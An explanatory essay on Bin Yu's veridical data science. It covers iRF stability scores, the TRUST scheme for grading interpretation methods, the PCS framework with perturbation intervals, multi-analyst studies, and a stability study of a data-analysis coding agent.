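Unlike ES, this score measures the stability of the finding that biologists want to interpret.

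Basu and colleagues measured the model's performance on 3,897 held-out sequences. At the threshold they used, 71% of the sequences that the model flagged as enhancers were enhancers. They then compared iRF's findings with prior knowledge. It found 20 pairs of transcription factors with a stability score above 0.5, and earlier studies had already reported 16 of them (80%) as physical interactions.

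This is good evidence that the method finds real biology, since a measurement error in the new data wouldn't usually reproduce the results of older experiments. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 253 possible pairs of the 23 transcription factors biologists had already reported, because a random list would also contain some known pairs. Basu and colleagues also warn that the interactions iRF finds need not be physical ones, so a known physical interaction makes a pair more plausible but doesn't prove that the pair controls an enhancer.

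A high stability score isn't enough to confirm an interaction. The pair Giant and Krüppel, one of the best-studied interactions in the early embryo, scored 1.0, but so did the trio Zelda, Giant and Twist, which was a new candidate for follow-up experiments. In *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Kumbier therefore treat iRF as a source of hypotheses. They write that causality implies predictability and stability "but not vice versa", and that neither predictability nor stability can replace a physical experiment. They hope that stable, predictive findings will hold up more often when tested, and cite the 80% in support.

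A later project, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), used a version of iRF to look for genes that jointly affect the mass of the heart's left ventricle, then collected new data by silencing genes in heart muscle cells grown from human stem cells. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, report that laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and interactions the method had suggested. This is stronger evidence than a match with the literature, because nobody knew the results in advance, but five is a small number. Even if they were a random sample of the method's suggestions, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 28% to 99%.

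### Grading interpretation methods

Sanchez and Yu use iRF as the model case for TRUST, a scheme for grading interpretation methods. Its five tiers, whose initials spell the name, require progressively stronger independent evidence. Sanchez and Yu worry that an unreliable explanation of an AI system creates a false sense of security, and they want people to be able to challenge the system's decisions. Yu (2026) presented TRUST on 1 September in a talk with the same title as the paper.

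Besides iRF, Sanchez and Yu grade three methods. CD-T traces which internal parts of a language model contribute to its output, and they consider its use on a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. SPEX hides words in a language model's input to find combinations that jointly affect its answer. Generative causal testing (GCT) produces a hypothesis about which concept activates a brain region, then tests it by presenting people in a scanner with a story written for the purpose.

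| Tier | What it requires | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-Aligned PDR Foundations | Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Rigorous Epistemic Grounding | Outputs that independent experts can check, ideally blinded | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Unifying Semantic Understanding | Stable outputs that mean the same to everyone involved | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
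| Scope Transferability | Success on dozens of varied tasks, and where the truth is known | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Targeted Prospective Validation | New experiments or interventions that confirm the findings | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

The order of the tiers fits the argument that stability isn't truth. Stability under perturbation belongs to the third tier, and the fifth requires new evidence from the world. TRUST also makes the essay's last set of questions more demanding. Yu suggested in 2015 that validation "might" need new data, but under TRUST a method can't reach the top tier without them.

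The grades are less convincing. Yu helped to develop all four methods, and she and Sanchez say that iRF inspired the scheme's principles, so it is unsurprising that iRF comes out best. They also count the 16 known fruit fly pairs towards iRF's grade for prospective validation, but those experiments came before the analysis, so the real prospective evidence is the heart study. GCT gets the same top grade even though its success rates varied and were generally below 80%, so readers can't infer from "Robust" in the fifth tier how often a method's findings hold up.

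## How the questions fed into the PCS framework

Five years after the essay, Yu and Karl Kumbier turned similar questions into instructions for documenting an analysis. In *Veridical Data Science*, their 2020 paper on the PCS framework, they ask analysts to keep a notebook of prose, code and plots that covers six steps. In a footnote, they call this list of steps "reminiscent" of the one in Yu's essay.

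That claim describes a resemblance, and the framework also had other sources. Yu told her former postdoc Merle Behr in *Interview, Building trust in medical AI algorithms with veridical data science* (2023) that she began to advocate stability in a 2012 lecture, three years before the essay. Rewolinski and Yu say the replication crisis of the early 2010s motivated PCS. The drug companies Amgen and Bayer could then replicate only 11% to 25% of major findings in preclinical cancer research.

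Yu and Kumbier don't match the six steps to the essay's questions, so the pairing in this table is an interpretation and not theirs.

| Step in the notebook | What the analyst records | Related sets in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | The real-world question, earlier work, and how an analysis could answer it | 1 Question, 5 Translation |
| Collection and storage | How the data arose, why they are relevant, and how others can get them | 2 Collection, 3 Meaning, 4 Relevance |
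| Cleaning and preprocessing | Each change to the raw data, the reason for it, and whether alternatives matter | None directly, though 3 Meaning and 6 Comparability help to find problems |
| Exploratory data analysis | Plots and summaries that influenced later decisions | 6 Comparability, 7 Visualization |
| Modelling and post-hoc analysis | The models, the perturbations and any null hypotheses | 8 Randomness, 9 Stability, 10 Validation |
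| Interpretation | What the results mean for the original question | 10 Validation, in part |

The last row is the loosest match. Yu's tenth set is about checking an analysis, while the notebook's last step is explaining the result to people who may act on it, which none of her ten sets covers.

### What the framework added

The biggest practical change is that analysts have to write down their answers, whereas they could work through the essay's questions without recording anything. In a PCS notebook, an analyst who trusts a child's total coma score over the sum of its parts has to say so, give a reason and include the code. A doctor who disagrees can then object to that particular choice. Outsiders can't do this with the PECARN head-injury rules because, as Rewolinski and Yu point out, the PECARN team published its data and forms but no cleaning or modelling code.

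Yu and Kumbier add a separate step for data cleaning, which the essay left out. They argue that anyone who cleans data assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on how they cleaned it. Analysts who can't justify that assumption should clean the data in several ways and interpret only the results that hold in all of them. Other researchers had already proposed a similar approach called "multiverse analysis", and Yu and Kumbier say they developed their version independently.

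PCS adds computability as a principle. The essay had described computing as work that already received plenty of attention. In PCS, computability matters because it limits which models and checks an analyst can run. A biologist looking for interactions among 1,000 genes has 499,500 pairs to consider, but about 41 billion groups of four. She has to restrict the search, and Yu and Kumbier want her to record why she chose that restriction and how it might affect her conclusions.

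The PCS framework also extends the stability tests in the essay's ninth set to every stage of the data science life cycle. A biologist who sees clusters of genes in a plot should check that they still appear under a different measure of similarity before calling them biologically meaningful. If she can translate her question into statistics in two reasonable ways, both should give roughly the same answer.

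### Measuring stability

Yu and Kumbier explain how to measure stability, which the essay doesn't do. Analysts define a target $T(D,\lambda)$, the result they care about, calculated from dataset $D$ with model $\lambda$. They also choose a collection of perturbed datasets, a collection $\Lambda$ of reasonable models, and a metric that summarises how much the target varies.

Before measuring that variation, the analyst screens out models that predict badly:

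$$\Lambda^* = \{\lambda \in \Lambda : \ell(h^{(\lambda)}, x, y) < \tau\}$$

Here $h^{(\lambda)}$ is the model's prediction function, $\ell$ measures the gap between its predictions, made from the features $x$, and the outcomes $y$, and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable error. The analyst then calculates the target for every model whose error is at most $\tau$ on every perturbed dataset and reports the spread, for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Yu and Kumbier call this a perturbation interval.

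Suppose an analyst wants to estimate one child's risk of an important brain injury. The analyst has five cleaned versions of the PECARN data, draws 100 bootstrap samples from each, and tries four models, one of which fails the screening. The other three give 1,500 estimates. If the interval runs from 0.1% to 0.2%, nearly all the estimates are below the 1-in-313 threshold (0.32%) for recommending a scan. If it runs from 0.1% to 0.9%, the recommendation depends on choices that another competent analyst might have made differently.

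Screening fixes a weakness in the essay's advice. Yu had suggested comparing different methods but had not said to check first that each worked well, so one poor model could make a sound conclusion look unstable. Screening still depends on a suitable error measure. A model that predicts no injury for any child would easily pass a test of overall accuracy, so Yu and Kumbier say the measure should reflect which errors are most serious.

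A perturbation interval resembles a confidence interval, and it is one if the analysis uses a single method and only bootstrap samples. With a broader set of perturbations, the percentiles describe the results of the analyses tried. They don't give the probability that the truth lies inside the interval, and an error common to all the analyses won't widen it.

### Who decides what is appropriate?

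Analysts choose the perturbations themselves, so someone who wants a stable result can choose gentle ones, such as dropping 1% of the data instead of 30%. Yu and Kumbier raise this objection and accept that the choices are subjective. They reply that ordinary statistical inference has the same problem, because probability models "have little objective meaning when the model is not justified". They would require analysts to defend their perturbations in the publication and the notebook, so that readers can challenge them and each field can work out which perturbations to expect.

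This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a standard confidence interval involves no judgment. It is less reassuring about the analyst who chooses gentle perturbations, because readers have to notice a bad choice and know what a better one would be.

No theory has settled the matter yet either. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, associate the name "veridical data science" with the general problem of integrating data, domain knowledge, modelling and computation. They write that fitting the practical steps into a general theory "has been an ongoing challenge". Yu and Kumbier also called for more theoretical work, to be done only after other researchers had tried the framework on enough real problems.

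### Nineteen versions of one dataset

In a graduate course that Yu taught at Berkeley in spring 2025, Rewolinski and Yu tested how much judgment calls matter. All 57 students had to clean the PECARN data, with the same documentation and instructions and with advice from a pediatric emergency doctor. Nineteen let the researchers use their cleaned versions, which differed widely. Some students kept less than 20% of the columns, and others dropped nearly a third of the children from the data.

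The researchers applied one fixed rule to all 19 versions. The rule recommended a scan for children with altered mental status or signs of a skull fracture, and every student had kept the columns it needed. The reported false negative rate ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. The researchers also drew 100 bootstrap samples from each version. The rate varied about as much between students as between bootstrap samples of one student's data, but its variance was higher between students, partly because of a few large outliers.

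The rates are hard to interpret. They can't be false negative rates in the usual sense, which is the share of injured children that a rule misses. PECARN's main analysis included 376 children with important injuries, so missing one of them would give a rate of 0.27%. A rate of 0.05% would require about 2,000 injured children, but the full public dataset has only about a thousand more children in total than that analysis.

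Rewolinski and Yu don't define the rate. They may have divided the number of missed injuries by the total number of children, in which case 0.05% and 0.38% of 43,000 would be about 20 and 160 missed injuries. The comparison with bootstrapping is still valid if they calculated the rate the same way throughout, but 0.05% doesn't necessarily mean that the rule misses almost no injured children.

In a second test, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 70% of each student's data and tested it on the rest, using the 1-in-313 threshold. The results therefore also depended on which columns the students chose. The interquartile range of the false negative rate (the width of the middle half of the values, which ignores outliers) was larger between students than between bootstrap samples for 14 of the 19 versions. Four versions still had missing values, which logistic regression can't handle,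 so the researchers cleaned those further.

These results come from volunteers in one course working on one dataset. Students may make odder choices than professionals, and an outlier could come from a mistake instead of a reasonable judgment call. But the students all had the same teachers and medical adviser, which probably made their choices more alike.

A smaller trial in 2021 had a similar result. Yu told Behr that three student teams, each working with an emergency doctor, followed the same cleaning guidelines but produced three different datasets. One team removed 23% of the data and got the best performance, which Yu thought very unlikely to hold up in a real clinic. This is a good reason to worry about cleaning in particular, because an analyst can, even unintentionally, make a rule look better by removing patients for whom it performs poorly.

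### Do professionals disagree as much?

A much larger study, which did not involve Yu, suggests that professionals' choices matter too. For *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 170 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists and gave each team one of two unpublished datasets. Some teams had to use measurements of 3,720 blue tit chicks to find out how competition with siblings affects the chicks' growth. The others had to find out how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings, using data from 351 plots of land in Australia.

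The teams mostly agreed about the direction of the effect in blue tits but not its size. Of 131 usable estimates, 118 showed less growth with more competition. Converted to correlations, the estimates ranged from about −0.91 to 0.36, with an average of −0.34. The teams agreed less about the eucalyptus seedlings. Fifteen of 79 estimates were significantly negative, 11 were significantly positive, and 53 were not significant. A journal reader who saw only one of these analyses could have found any of these three results.

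Some of this variation arose because the teams were answering slightly different questions. For instance, they had to decide what counted as growth, and the data included both the chicks' mass and the length of a leg bone. This is the translation problem in Yu's fifth set of questions, and a team wouldn't discover it by trying more models on one measure of growth.

Gould and colleagues also had other researchers review the teams' methods without seeing the results. Analyses with unusual results were no more likely to get poor reviews. An unusual result isn't necessarily wrong, but this finding is a problem for Yu and Kumbier's reply to the charge of subjectivity. If reviewers can't tell from a description of the methods which choices will produce an outlying result, then someone has to run the alternatives, as PCS requires, as well as publish a justification.

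Studies like this can make disagreement look worse than it is if they count only significant results. In another study, 73 teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and Yu told Behr that it gives "very strong support for PCS". Of the teams' estimates, 25% were significantly negative and 17% significantly positive. But Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90% of the standardized estimates were between −0.037 and 0.037. Most of the teams had found an effect close to zero and described it differently. The blue tit estimates, by contrast, did differ in size.

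None of these studies tests whether PCS helps. Such a test would need to compare teams that follow the framework with teams that don't, on a problem with a known answer.

### Yu's advice on AI

In an undated workshop abstract, *Veridical Data Science and PCS Uncertainty Quantification*, Yu writes that hidden judgment calls are also "often responsible" for the "dangers" of AI, because they create uncertainty well beyond the variation between samples. She gives no evidence there that this happens often. The student experiment supports a narrower claim, that data-cleaning choices can change how safe a medical rule appears to be.

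The problem is harder to fix when different organisations make the choices. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (Alaa and Yu, 2024) discusses large models that a company trains on broad data and hospitals then adapt to their own tasks. A hospital's analysts usually can't see how the company selected its training data, and couldn't afford to retrain the model to test other choices. Alaa and Yu want companies to document these decisions, and users to report how much the output changes when they change the prompt.

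Rewolinski and Yu recommend that analysts who use chatbots give the same prompt to several systems, reword it without changing its meaning, and check the answer against reliable outside sources. Comparing systems and rewording prompts are stability checks, so they miss any error that all the systems have learned from the same web pages, which only the outside sources can catch. They also tell analysts to have AI write modelling code in small pieces, and not to let it draw conclusions from plots.

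They warned in 2025 that their specific recommendations might not hold in a few years, but that the general approach would. The advice about small pieces is already hard to apply to AI agents that take a dataset and a question and carry out the whole analysis. Yu and her colleagues studied these agents in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, April 2026). They gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and had it answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

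The agent analysed each dataset 100 times under small perturbations, such as extra irrelevant columns or a prompt that strongly suggested the answer. It then did another 100 analyses after the researchers had shuffled the values in every column, which destroyed any real relationships. The researchers considered a yes well supported only if the average score on the real data was significantly above 50 and the scores on real and shuffled data overlapped by less than 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical distributions.

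Five datasets passed both checks. Another five failed both, with average scores below 50. The last, about schools, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent's yes was too similar to its answers on noise. The agent's average answer was no on five of the six datasets that didn't pass both checks, so it wasn't necessarily wrong on all six. But at least one run on every dataset produced a yes, so someone who runs the agent only once could be misled.

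Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't solve this. The researchers had a supervising agent estimate how often a slightly different analysis would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequencies at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

The checks also involve judgment calls. Raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.3 would have let the schools dataset pass, and lowering it to 0.1 would have made a mortgage dataset with an overlap of 0.102 fail. One perturbation swaps the column names but leaves the column descriptions unchanged. Rewolinski and colleagues think this shouldn't affect an experienced data scientist, but a careful one might well become less confident after noticing that the names and descriptions disagree.

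The study covers only one agent, which may have seen these published datasets in training. It also compares the agent with people on the question of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Three data scientists scored the reports of 29 human teams on the same scale, and 76% of the reports were scored as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. The human scores varied more than the agent's, which Rewolinski and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of the task.
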